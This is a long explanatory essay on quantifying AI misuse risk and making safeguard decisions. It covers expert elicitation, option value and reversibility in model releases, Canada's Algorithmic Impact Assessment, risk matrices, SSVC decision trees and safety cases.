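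AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, though, and the workaround is crude. The best system they knew of on BountyBench had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47, where 1 is the easiest. These ranks add up to 113, while the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105. Adding the 15th would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

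The researchers ran each risk model at two levels of AI ability: the best systems in October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the second level may now be more relevant. At the first level, AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. At the second, the total expected damage was considerably higher still. No single factor drove the increase across the scenarios.

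In the other two scenarios, spying by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The tools may have hindered skilled attackers, or the method may be at fault. For eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates came from a language model simulating various experts, and its ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average, even if the attack is unchanged.

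The model also leaves out safeguards and any improvement in the victims' defences. Murray and colleagues point out that it would be easy to add safeguards by multiplying the result by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. For the invented developer, if restricting access to vetted customers kept out four in five attackers and so prevented 80% of the harm, this probability would be about 20%. The model could then be used to estimate how much risk a safeguard removes, which capability thresholds don't show.

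Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions yet. They consider the comparisons between scenarios and factors more useful, for example to decide where defenders should spend their money. They are right to be cautious, because there is hardly any data to check the totals against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), their companion paper on the general method, raises the same problem.

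### Asking experts

When data are missing, risk modellers ask experts for estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert estimates for the risks of power plants. The difficulty is asking questions that get more from experts than their first impressions.

In a Delphi study, experts make estimates on their own, learn what the others think, and then estimate again. Murray and colleagues ran one for the ransomware scenario. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For every factor and every level of AI ability, each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay between them, and a best guess, and wrote out their reasons. The experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop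 led by superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and gave a second, final set of estimates.

Ten factors and five tasks from each benchmark meant 50 sets of estimates per expert for one scenario, though the organisers dropped the factors that already had a probability of at least 85%. This workload is the main reason the estimates elsewhere came from a language model instead of experts.

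The experts agreed much more on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of this may be because a probability, unlike a number of attackers, can't go above 100%. The final distribution was so lopsided that more than three quarters of the simulated results were below the average increase in risk, because a minority of very bad results pulled the average up.

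The language model's probability estimates for the same scenario differed from the experts' by 6% on average, but its quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Readers of a scorecard that gave only one of the two totals would not see this disagreement.

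Some individual answers were also odd. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. These answers seem more likely to reflect fatigue or a misreading than considered opinions, and they are a reason to ask experts to explain their numbers.

Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight, but they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when further from the group's average, as someone who took the others' disagreement seriously might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This shows which experts adjust for disagreement, but not which are right, since the whole group could be mistaken.

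The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by their performance. Before the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a median and the 5th and 95th percentiles for each. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th percentile. A statistical test converts the difference between this pattern and the actual one into a calibration score between 0 and 1. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1, while an overconfident expert with five true answers in each of the four ranges scores about 0.0001.

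Experts scored on calibration alone could do well by copying long-run averages and giving very wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, and experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off can get zero weight.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones, and such questions are hard to find for AI risk. Organisers could ask how many ransomware attacks took place last year, or how an older model scored on a test it took after the expert last read about it. But an expert who knows last year's crime figures well may not know how much next year's models will help criminals. Test questions would still be worth trying, because they can at least identify people whose ranges are far too narrow.

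### Three experts and one break-even

Suppose the developer in this example asks three experts for the probability that its model is dangerous. They answer 1%, 4% and 10%. The developer can combine these into a median of 4%, a mean of 5%, or a geometric mean (the cube root of 1 × 4 × 10) of 3.4%.

| | Probability | Loss if unrestricted | Loss if restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 10 | 22 |
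| Second expert | 4% | 40 | 28 |
| Third expert | 10% | 100 | 40 |
| Geometric mean | 3.4% | 34 | 27 |
| Median | 4% | 40 | 28 |
| Mean | 5% | 50 | 30 |

All three summaries exceed the break-even of 2.5%, so the developer should restrict the model whichever summary it uses. But the first expert's estimate is below 2.5%, and if that expert is right, restricting the model loses 12 more than releasing it unrestricted.

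The mean is the best-supported choice here if the developer trusts the experts equally. Expected loss rises in proportion to probability, so averaging the experts' probabilities gives the same answer as averaging their losses: (10 + 40 + 100)/3 = 50 and (22 + 28 + 40)/3 = 30. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single high estimate, which is a drawback if that estimate might be correct. With answers of 0.5%, 1.5% and 10%, the choice of method would decide the outcome, because the mean would be 4%, the median 1.5% and the geometric mean about 2%. The developer should therefore choose its method before it hears the answers.

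Unequal weights could also change the result. If the other two experts share the remaining weight equally, the weighted mean falls below 2.5% only when the first expert has more than 75% of the total weight. Cooke's method could produce such weights if that expert did very well on the test questions and the others did badly.

The individual estimates should stay on the scorecard because the break-even can move. If better evidence showed that restriction prevents only half of the harm, the break-even would rise to 4%. The mean would still support restriction, but the geometric mean would support release, and the median would equal the break-even. A reader who sees only "above break-even" or a single figure of 4% can't tell that the decision now depends on which average is used.

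The spread may also help the developer decide what to find out next. Suppose all three experts thought, before the test, that the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Disagreement about how often the test misses dangerous models could alone explain their different answers. The first expert would have to believe that it misses about 9% of them, the second 38%, and the third 100%, in which case passing the test is no evidence of safety. If this is why they disagree, arguing further about the model itself would be of little use, and the developer should measure the test's miss rate instead.

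The developer can calculate the value of settling the disagreement. It now restricts the model and expects an average loss of 30. If it could learn which expert was right before deciding, it would release the model in the first case and restrict it in the other two, for an average loss of (10 + 28 + 40)/3 = 26. Testing that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 4, or $4 million. If all three experts had said 4%, the median would have been the same, but there would have been no disagreement to settle.

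## Why does reversibility matter, and how can it be scored?

More testing is worth doing only if the developer can still act on the result. The developer can restrict the invented model after a bad test if customers use it over the internet, but can do very little if it has already published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), because anyone with a copy can keep running the model. The developer's scorecard entry for reversibility was "mixed", which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

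### Harm, release and safeguard

Reversibility applies separately to the harm, the release, and the safeguard. The harm is reversible if somebody can repair it, the release if the developer can withdraw the model, and the safeguard if the developer can lift it later without a lasting loss.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Nobody can recall a published model that writes junk mail, but the recipients can delete the mail. A developer can switch off a hosted model that has helped someone start an epidemic, but that does nothing for the people who have died. For the invented model, the answers depend partly on how the developer releases it:

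| | Published weights | Access over the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone repair the harm? | Partly: victims can restore files from backups, but cannot make stolen data secret again | The same |
| Can the developer withdraw the release? | No, once others have copied the weights | Mostly, if it notices the danger |
| Can the developer lift the safeguard later? | Yes: it can publish weights that it has held back | Yes: it can open access to everyone, though some customers may have left |

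Releasing a hosted model is only mostly reversible, because switching the model off doesn't take back any attack code it has already written. The developer also has to notice that something is wrong, so a release it could withdraw in an hour is not very reversible if nobody is monitoring it.

A developer can't undo publishing a model's weights, but if it waits, it can still publish them next quarter.

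### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studying land worked out what this asymmetry is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article that year, considered choices such as whether to develop a wild area. Suppose nobody knows yet whether a forest contains valuable genetic information. Farmers can clear the forest later if it turns out to contain nothing special, but if they clear it now, they can't get it back.

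An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average benefit of clearing the forest with the average benefit of preserving it. This leaves out the possibility of waiting, learning what the forest contains and then choosing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the omission in a model with two periods. Let *N* be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and *D* the later benefit of developing it. Both are uncertain today. Someone who will learn their values before choosing can expect

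E[max(*N*, *D*)],

the average of the better option in each possible situation. Someone who must choose without learning anything can expect only

max(E[*N*], E[*D*]),

the better of the two averages. The first amount is never smaller than the second, because a person who knows the situation can always pick the option that is best in it, while a person who doesn't know must pick the same option in all of them. The difference is the option value, which many economists call "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept. It does not depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher admits that he, like generations of other analysts, had simply replaced uncertain future benefits by their averages.

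### Publish now or wait a quarter

In a variant of the invented case, the chance that the model has the dangerous capability is 4%, and the developer wants to publish the weights. Restricting access to vetted customers is therefore not an option. Publishing now brings benefits of 30 this quarter and 100 later (in millions of dollars, as before), but does harm of 1,000 if the model is dangerous. The expected result is

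30 + 100 − 0.04 × 1,000 = 90.

Never publishing brings 0, so an ordinary sum favours publishing. But a conclusive test will be ready in three months. If the developer waits for it, it loses the first 30 and then publishes only if the model is harmless, which brings

0.96 × 100 = 96.

Waiting is better by 6. If the developer waited the three months and learned nothing, it would expect only 100 − 40 = 60 from publishing. The test is therefore worth 96 − 60 = 36 to a developer that has not yet published. The developer gives up 30 by waiting for the test, so the net gain is 6.

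Economists have called both of these figures "option value". Fisher argued that the environmental concept was formally equivalent to the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that they differ. The environmental concept measures the value of learning once the decision-maker has held back, which is 36 here. Dixit and Pindyck's concept measures the net gain from holding back, which is 6. A scorecard should specify which option value it reports, because anyone who adds 36 to the case for waiting must also subtract the 30 lost by waiting.

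The choice also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. If that probability is *p*, publishing now brings 130 − 1,000*p* and waiting brings 100 − 100*p*. Waiting is better when 900*p* is more than 30, which means *p* is above about 3.3%. Under the ordinary sum, which compares publishing now with never publishing, publishing looks better until *p* reaches 13%. A developer that overlooked the option to wait would therefore publish too early if *p* were between 3.3% and 13%.

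Now suppose that the developer offers the model over the internet instead, with the same benefits. It runs the test during the first quarter and withdraws the model if the test shows danger. Attackers then have only three months, and the harm in that time is 100 rather than 1,000. Releasing now brings

30 − 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 100 = 30 − 4 + 96 = 122.

This is 26 more than waiting. The model and the 4% chance of danger are the same as before, but now the developer should release immediately. This holds for any probability of danger below 30%, because the expected harm in the first quarter (100*p*) is then less than the 30 lost by waiting.

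This result depends heavily on how much harm withdrawing the model would prevent. Attackers could use the three months to install backdoors in thousands of systems and keep using them after the model is withdrawn. If the first quarter's harm were the full 1,000, releasing now would score only 30 − 40 + 96 = 86, and waiting would again score higher. The two options score equally when the first quarter's harm is 750. A developer that wants to justify an early release by its power to withdraw the model should therefore estimate the first quarter's harm, which is harder than confirming that it can withdraw the model.

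If the developer received all the benefits but bore only a tenth of the harm, publishing the weights now would bring it 130 − 0.04 × 100 = 126, compared with 96 for waiting. Keeping the choice open mostly benefits the people who might be harmed, but the developer makes the decision.

### Scales in use

OpenAI's criterion for tracking a danger, "instantaneous or irremediable", covers harms that people feel before anyone has time to withdraw the model and harms that have no feasible remedy, which are permanent even if they happen slowly. A slow, repairable harm does not meet the criterion, however large it is.

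OpenAI applies the criterion somewhat loosely. It calls AI self-improvement "potentially irremediable" because a rapid acceleration in AI abilities would be hard to track and could have severe, unpredictable consequences. This argument concerns losing the ability to notice and respond, which is different from a harm that nobody can repair.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, but it has no scale for scoring their reversibility. Reassessment could lead to weaker or stronger safeguards, though stronger ones would come too late for model weights that are already published.

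Canada has used a scale with four steps. It applies to federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied in 2024 describes the typical effects of decisions at each level:

| Level | Impact | Reversibility and duration | Who approves the system |
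|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | No special approval |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | The Treasury Board |

At levels III and IV, a human also has to make the final decision.

Each level of the scale combines reversibility with duration, but how long an impact lasts often doesn't match how hard it is to reverse. A benefit payment may be wrongly stopped for only a month, but if the family loses its home in that month, a later payment won't restore the home. A wrong entry in a register may last for years and take a clerk five minutes to correct. Neither case clearly fits one level. The levels also include the size of the impact, so none of them fits a small but permanent harm.

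The guidance has since changed. The earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that sets a system's impact level, distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), added the context in which a system operates and the risk from its data, while keeping the four grades of reversibility. The May 2026 version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* also includes these two considerations alongside reversibility and duration.

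In practice the level depends on a total of points, and reversibility contributes few of them. One completed questionnaire in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a system that replaces human decisions about social assistance. The department answered that the impacts were reversible and probably brief, and each answer added one point. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. For the reversibility question, that option is presumably "reversible", so not knowing whether a harm can be reversed gets the same score as saying it can. A safeguard scorecard should instead treat a harm as irreversible until somebody has explained how to repair it.

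Human rights assessments have a better definition of repair. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, as the Alan Turing Institute explains them, the severity of a harm depends on its gravity, how many people it affects, and its "remediability", which is the ability to restore people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before. "Equivalent" allows for compensation. Full repayment can put a company that lost money to criminals in an equivalent situation, but no payment can do that for a patient whose psychiatric records have become public.

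None of these scales asks whether a developer can withdraw a model, which decided the worked example. An AI scorecard could replace the single word with three short answers, and with amounts where possible. For the hosted version of the invented model:

- **Harm:** victims can recover money and files, but not stolen secrets.
- **Release:** the developer can withdraw the model. If it does so after three months, the harm is 100 instead of 1,000.
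- **Safeguard:** the developer can lift a restriction at any time, but loses 30 for each quarter's delay.

### The dispute over precaution

Environmental law has a long-running argument about how far uncertainty justifies caution. Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators should act against any possible significant harm, even if the evidence is incomplete. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objects that regulation and inaction both create risks, so the principle forbids every option and is "literally paralyzing". He suspects people find it helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others, partly from a false belief that nature is benign.

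The objection also applies to AI. Withholding the invented model might leave defenders without a tool that finds flaws before criminals do, and a successful attack during the delay is as permanent as any other. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes the same difficulty in climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids irrecoverable spending, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, which may also be irreversible.

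The calculation should include the harm from delay. In the worked example, waiting was worth 96 and publishing 90. If defenders could use the published model to prevent damage of 10 in the first quarter, publishing would be worth 100 and the developer should go ahead. The option-value argument favours whichever choice is easier to change later, provided that the lost benefits and the harm from delay are small enough, so it doesn't always favour caution.

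Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle on these grounds. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while waiting for new information. The developer in the example pays a premium of 30 for something worth 36. If a quarter's delay lost the developer 40, the option would be too expensive. The narrower principle is more useful than the strong one because it recognizes that a precaution can be too expensive.

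Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time only runs forwards. Someone who waits three months, for example, never gets that time back. If every option is irreversible, the label can't help anyone choose between them.

Sunstein distinguishes two ways to make the word more useful. The first is option value, which concerns how much flexibility an action takes away. A developer that withholds loses revenue of 30 but can still publish later, whereas one that publishes can no longer withhold. The second concerns losses that are different in kind, such as the extinction of a species, for which there is no real substitute. The calculation above covers only the first meaning, which is another reason to list deaths and other irreplaceable losses separately from money. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. The OECD notes that a cleared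 forest may grow back and look much the same, though its ecology will be different.

The size of option values in practice is also uncertain, and OECD found only a handful of studies. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, but that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Another study asked 158 people what they would pay to clean up a lake in Iowa. They would pay less if they had to give up the chance to learn more before committing, and the difference was more than 75% of the average payment. Forests and lakes are a poor guide to AI releases, and OECD considers the size of an option value less important than whether the possibility of waiting changes the decision.

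The objection that should worry developers most is that waiting has no value if nobody learns anything. The worked example assumed a conclusive test. Suppose instead that the test misses some dangerous models, and that the developer publishes any model that passes. Each percentage point of misses then takes 0.36 off the value of waiting:

| Dangerous models that the test misses | Result of waiting |
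|---|---|
| None | 96.0 |
| 10% | 92.4 |
| 60% | 74.4 |
| All | 60.0 |

Publishing now brings 90, so waiting is worthwhile only if the test misses fewer than about 17% of dangerous models. The developer's initial weak test might miss 60%, so it would not justify a delay. A more accurate test might not justify one either if it is slow. If the test took two quarters, and the second quarter reduced the later benefits by another 30, waiting for a perfect result would bring 0.96 × 70 = 67.2, less than the 90 from publishing now.

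If the chance of danger were 15% and no better evidence were coming, the developer should not publish the weights at all, because the expected harm of 150 would exceed the benefits of 130.

A developer can learn some things only when people use the model, such as which customers try to misuse it and how often they succeed. With a limited release over the internet, the developer can gather some of this information and still withdraw the model.

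## How are the entries combined into a decision?

The entries in the hypothetical developer's scorecard support different decisions. The tests found nothing dangerous, but they were poor tests, and the possible harm is large. The developer has to apply a rule or rely on someone's judgment to choose between restricting the model and releasing it to everyone.

Several of the methods for combining entries need numbers, so the developer scores each entry from 1 to 5. A higher score is always worse.

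| Entry | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of evidence | 4 | One test suite, little effort, no outside repeat |
| Capability | 2 | The tests found no dangerous ability |
| Likelihood | 3 | The experts' median is 4%, in a band from 1% to 10% |
| Severity | 4 | Harm of 1,000, or $1 billion |
| Irreversibility | 2 | The developer can withdraw a hosted model, though stolen data stays stolen |

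### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight. With equal weights, the invented model gets (4 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/5 = 3.0. The developer decided beforehand to restrict any model that scores 3.5 or more, so it does not restrict this one.

In a weighted sum, a good score on one entry can make up for a bad score on another, and the weights determine by how much. With equal weights, a one-point drop in irreversibility cancels a one-point rise in severity. The sum also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which an ordinal scale does not guarantee.

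The developer would have to change the weights a lot to bring the average above the cut-off. Tripling the weights for severity and weakness of evidence raises the average only to (12 + 2 + 3 + 12 + 2)/9 = 3.44, which is still too low. Quadrupling them raises it to 39/11, or 3.55, which is enough.

### How Canada's assessment adds up

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns automated government decisions to one of four impact levels, is a weighted sum with a deduction for safeguards. Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat divides the points like this:

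| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The Secretariat decides how many points each question is worth by judging how significant it is relative to the others, according to Kaye in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. As a result, questions about data can add slightly more to the score than questions about how the system affects people.

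The level follows in three steps:

1. The department adds up its risk points.
2. If it has at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points, it takes 15% off the risk points. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, it needs 62 points.
3. It divides the result by 169. Up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

A project with 90 risk points scores 90/169, or 53%, which is Level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from its risk points, which lowers the score to 76.5/169, or 45%, and puts the project at Level II. If it has only 61, the department deducts nothing and the project stays at Level III.

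So a single mitigation point can decide the level, and therefore how much human involvement the directive requires. That point could come from almost any mitigation question, whether or not it relates to the project's main risk. One department earned a point for documenting how it had resolved problems with its data.

The deduction is also all or nothing. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, and one with 77 gets the same deduction as one with 62. The deduction changes the level only for projects near a boundary. Projects with 87 to 99 risk points can drop from Level III to Level II, but a project with 110 stays at Level III even with the deduction.

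### When the department does not know

Departments must choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they can't answer, not only the one about reversibility. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for risk questions, where an unknown risk is scored as low.

Suppose the department with 90 risk points can't answer questions that account for 10 of them. Its score falls to 80/169, or 47%, which puts the project at Level II without any deduction for mitigation. Leaving those questions unanswered has the same effect on the level as earning 62 points for safeguards. A better rule would calculate the score twice, once with the lowest-scoring answers to those questions and once with the highest, and report the project as Level II or III until the answers are known.

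Reviewers may catch some of these gaps. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells them to check the answers against the available information first, and not to continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. However, only projects at Level II or higher need a review, so a project that is at Level I because its department left risk questions unanswered may never get one.

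The total can hide details of a system, as one published assessment shows. Canada's employment department had a backlog of employment insurance claims whose benefits might need recalculating, and about 300,000 more arrived each year. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that officers could close the "unchanged" cases and focus on the rest. The Government of Canada lists the system at Level I, with 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, and allows it to make decisions without direct human involvement.

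Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data, such as whether the system uses personal information. The effect on people's economic interests added one point, because the department rated it "little to no impact". In the same answer, the department said that at worst the model would close the claim of someone who was entitled to a higher benefit. It put the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%. Staff check some closed cases at random and recalculate if a claimant asks, but a claimant who doesn't know about the mistake has no reason to ask. "Little to no impact" seems too low a rating for someone living on unemployment benefit. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so its 30 points can't be compared with today's maximum of 169.

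The department rated its own system, as all departments do. An official who oversees the scheme told Kaye that the assessments vary in quality and are better when lawyers and subject specialists take part alongside computer scientists.

### Risk matrices and gates

A risk matrix uses only two of the entries, likelihood and severity. The developer multiplies them and rates a product of 1 to 6 as low, 7 to 14 as medium, and 15 to 25 as high. The developer restricts only models rated high. The invented model scores 3 × 4 = 12, which is medium, so the developer releases it without restrictions.

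The matrix assumes that the decision depends only on likelihood and severity. The weak evidence affects the result only if the assessors raised the likelihood because of it. The categories are also too coarse for this case, since the break-even point of 2.5% falls inside the band that scores a 3. Unrestricted release has the lower expected loss at a likelihood of 2% (20 against 24), but restriction has the lower expected loss at 9% (38 against 90). Both likelihoods get the same score, so the matrix leads to the wrong choice for one of them wherever the developer draws the line between medium and high. Matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

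A gate is a condition that determines the decision regardless of the other scores. For example, the developer could restrict any model that scores at least 4 on both severity and weakness of evidence. The invented model meets this condition, so the developer restricts it despite its low scores for capability and irreversibility. The gates in AgentStripes limit an agent's level in the same way.

An organisation that uses a gate assumes that the gate's condition is serious enough to override everything else, including a very low probability of danger. If the invented model had only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, restricting it would lose 20.2 and releasing it would lose 1, but the gate would still restrict it as long as the evidence was poor. Organisations therefore sometimes write exceptions into their gates. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps software companies handle reports of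 security flaws, normally declines a case if the report is already public, but makes an exception if the flaw affects several suppliers, is extremely useful to attackers and threatens public safety.

### Decision trees

That exception comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a scheme built to replace a numeric score. Organisations learn of more software flaws than they can fix at once, and many rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number up to 10. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019) proposed SSVC as an alternative, and a second version with the same title (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) revised it.

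Spring and colleagues object to CVSS mainly because it measures a flaw's technical severity, which doesn't translate into clear advice about what to do. "Decisions are not numbers," they write. The scores are also imprecise. The designers of CVSS meant a score to be accurate to within half a point, and the recommended line between "high" and "critical" is 9.0. Spring and colleagues calculate that a flaw with a score of 8.9 has a 40% chance of really being critical. Different analysts also often score the same flaw differently.

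With SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. An organisation that has to decide how soon to install a fix answers four:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Are attackers using the flaw? | No evidence; a working example is public; active attacks |
| How exposed is the system? | Small; controlled; open |
| How useful is the flaw to an attacker? | Laborious; efficient; super effective |
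| How bad is the impact on safety and on the organisation's work? | Low; medium; high; very high |

The organisation can take one of four actions: defer the fix, install it during scheduled maintenance, install it before scheduled maintenance, or stop other work to install it immediately. For example, if a working attack is public, the system's exposure is controlled, the flaw is laborious to exploit and the impact is medium, the organisation waits for scheduled maintenance. If the impact is low and the other answers are the same, it defers the fix.

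The answers are ordinal, but nobody adds or multiplies them. The method therefore doesn't assume equal distances between answers, and good answers don't have to dilute a bad one. For example, when an analyst combines safety with the effect on the organisation's work, a catastrophic safety impact always makes the combined impact "very high", even if the work would carry on as normal.

The people who design the tree choose an action for every combination of answers, and those choices reflect their tolerance for risk. Two teams can use the same questions and still disagree about the action for one combination. Spring and colleagues have found it useful that someone can say "I'm unsure about row 16", which is easier to discuss than whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4. An analyst can also see which new fact would change the action, and watch for it.

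The drawback is that the tree grows quickly as questions are added. The four questions above have 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations of answers, and a fifth question with three answers would make 324. Spring and colleagues suggest that a tree with four actions may be too big once it has about 60 combinations, and their own example is well above that. They recommend shuffling the answers to one question at random and checking how much the actions change. If the actions don't change, the question can be removed.

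The trees have also not been shown to lead to better choices. Spring and colleagues call them hypotheses that need testing. The United States' cybersecurity agency, CISA, has a customised tree for the federal government, and its *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* offers a calculator that takes users through it. This shows that a large organisation finds the method usable, but not that the method helps it fix the right flaws first.

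A tree for the invented developer could be very small:

1. Have tests shown the dangerous capability? If so, restrict.
2. If not, have they ruled it out? If so, release without restriction.
3. If they have done neither, is the severity 4 or more? If so, restrict until a better test is available. Otherwise, release and monitor.

The hypothetical model reaches the third question in the decision tree, and the developer restricts it for now. The tree keeps "we don't know" as a separate answer, while averaging converts it to a number and combines it with the other scores.

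### Written safety cases

A safety case uses a written argument, rather than a formula, to connect the evidence to a claim. The method goes back to British workplace law in the 1970s, when a committee found that rules prescribing specific safety measures encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain then began requiring operators to assess and justify the safety of their own sites. Its oil and gas, railway and defence sectors now use safety cases.

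Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and an argument as the rule that takes the reader from the evidence to the claim. The invented developer's case for an unrestricted release might look like this:

- **Claim:** The model cannot help attackers break into computer systems.
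- **Evidence:** It failed the tasks in the developer's test suite.
- **Argument:** A model with this ability would have succeeded at some of those tasks.

The argument is the weak part, because the testers made little effort to draw the ability out. A reviewer can point to that sentence and reject it, but an average of 3.0 wouldn't show which part is weak. After a rejection, the developer could run a better test or try a different claim, such as that the model gives attackers no more help than tools they already have.

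Comparisons of this kind are common for AI, but Lee and colleagues warn that the baseline can be weak, since nobody may ever have certified the older system as safe. They also explain why AI is a poor fit for the traditional safety case. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, so its safety case stays largely valid until someone changes the design. AI developers, by contrast, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. And when a company builds a product on another firm's model, that firm may change the model without notice, leaving the company with a safety case for a system it no longer uses.

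A safety case also relies on judgement for the hardest step, which is deciding whether the whole argument is strong enough. Two experienced reviewers may disagree about this.

### Numbers for confidence in an argument

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. In most of their methods, an analyst rates each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the ratings step by step into a rating for the main claim. Some methods use Bayesian networks, which link the claims by conditional probabilities. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory or related theories, which divide each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This suits safeguard decisions because it distinguishes a claim with evidence against it from a claim that nobody has tested.

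Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these methods for NASA. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' example, then altered it to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third's example was not suited to this test.

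One problem was that plenty of good evidence could hide a failure. In one argument, a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with 21 separate hazards:

| Version of the argument | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| All the evidence is favourable | 0.801 |
| The evidence for one hazard turns out to be bad | 0.765 |
| The same bad evidence, but 19 of the other hazards count as one | 0.079 |

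In the second row, engineers would want to know why a check had failed, but the confidence has barely moved and the method still rates the argument as acceptable. An ordinary average reduces the effect of a low score in much the same way, since twenty items at 0.80 and one at 0.05 average 0.76. The third row describes the same system with the same evidence and changes only how hazards are counted, but the argument is now unacceptable. An AI developer could get the same effect by splitting one easy test into 19.

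Another method takes account of whether the list of hazards is complete. In its inventors' example, 85% confidence that the list was complete led to 89% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence in the list to 0.1%, the confidence in safety fell only to 86%. Someone who thought the list was almost certainly incomplete should be much less sure that the system was safe.

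In a third method, the analyst judges a list of hazards partly by whether its checker was independent of its author and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two incompetent engineers who work independently and whose records document their incompetence. An analyst could truthfully answer yes to both questions, and the method would give the list a very high rating. Any scorecard can fail this way if analysts only have to check that a document exists, without reading it.

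A fourth problem affects scorecards that have one entry for likelihood and one for severity. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems, each with several ways to fail. In the first, catastrophic failure is extremely rare and trivial failure is frequent. In the second, catastrophic failure is frequent and trivial failure is extremely rare. The expected harm differs by a factor of at least 100,000, but a method that summarised the frequencies and severities separately gave both systems the same result. A scorecard for an AI model that can do several kinds of harm therefore needs a likelihood and a severity for each kind.

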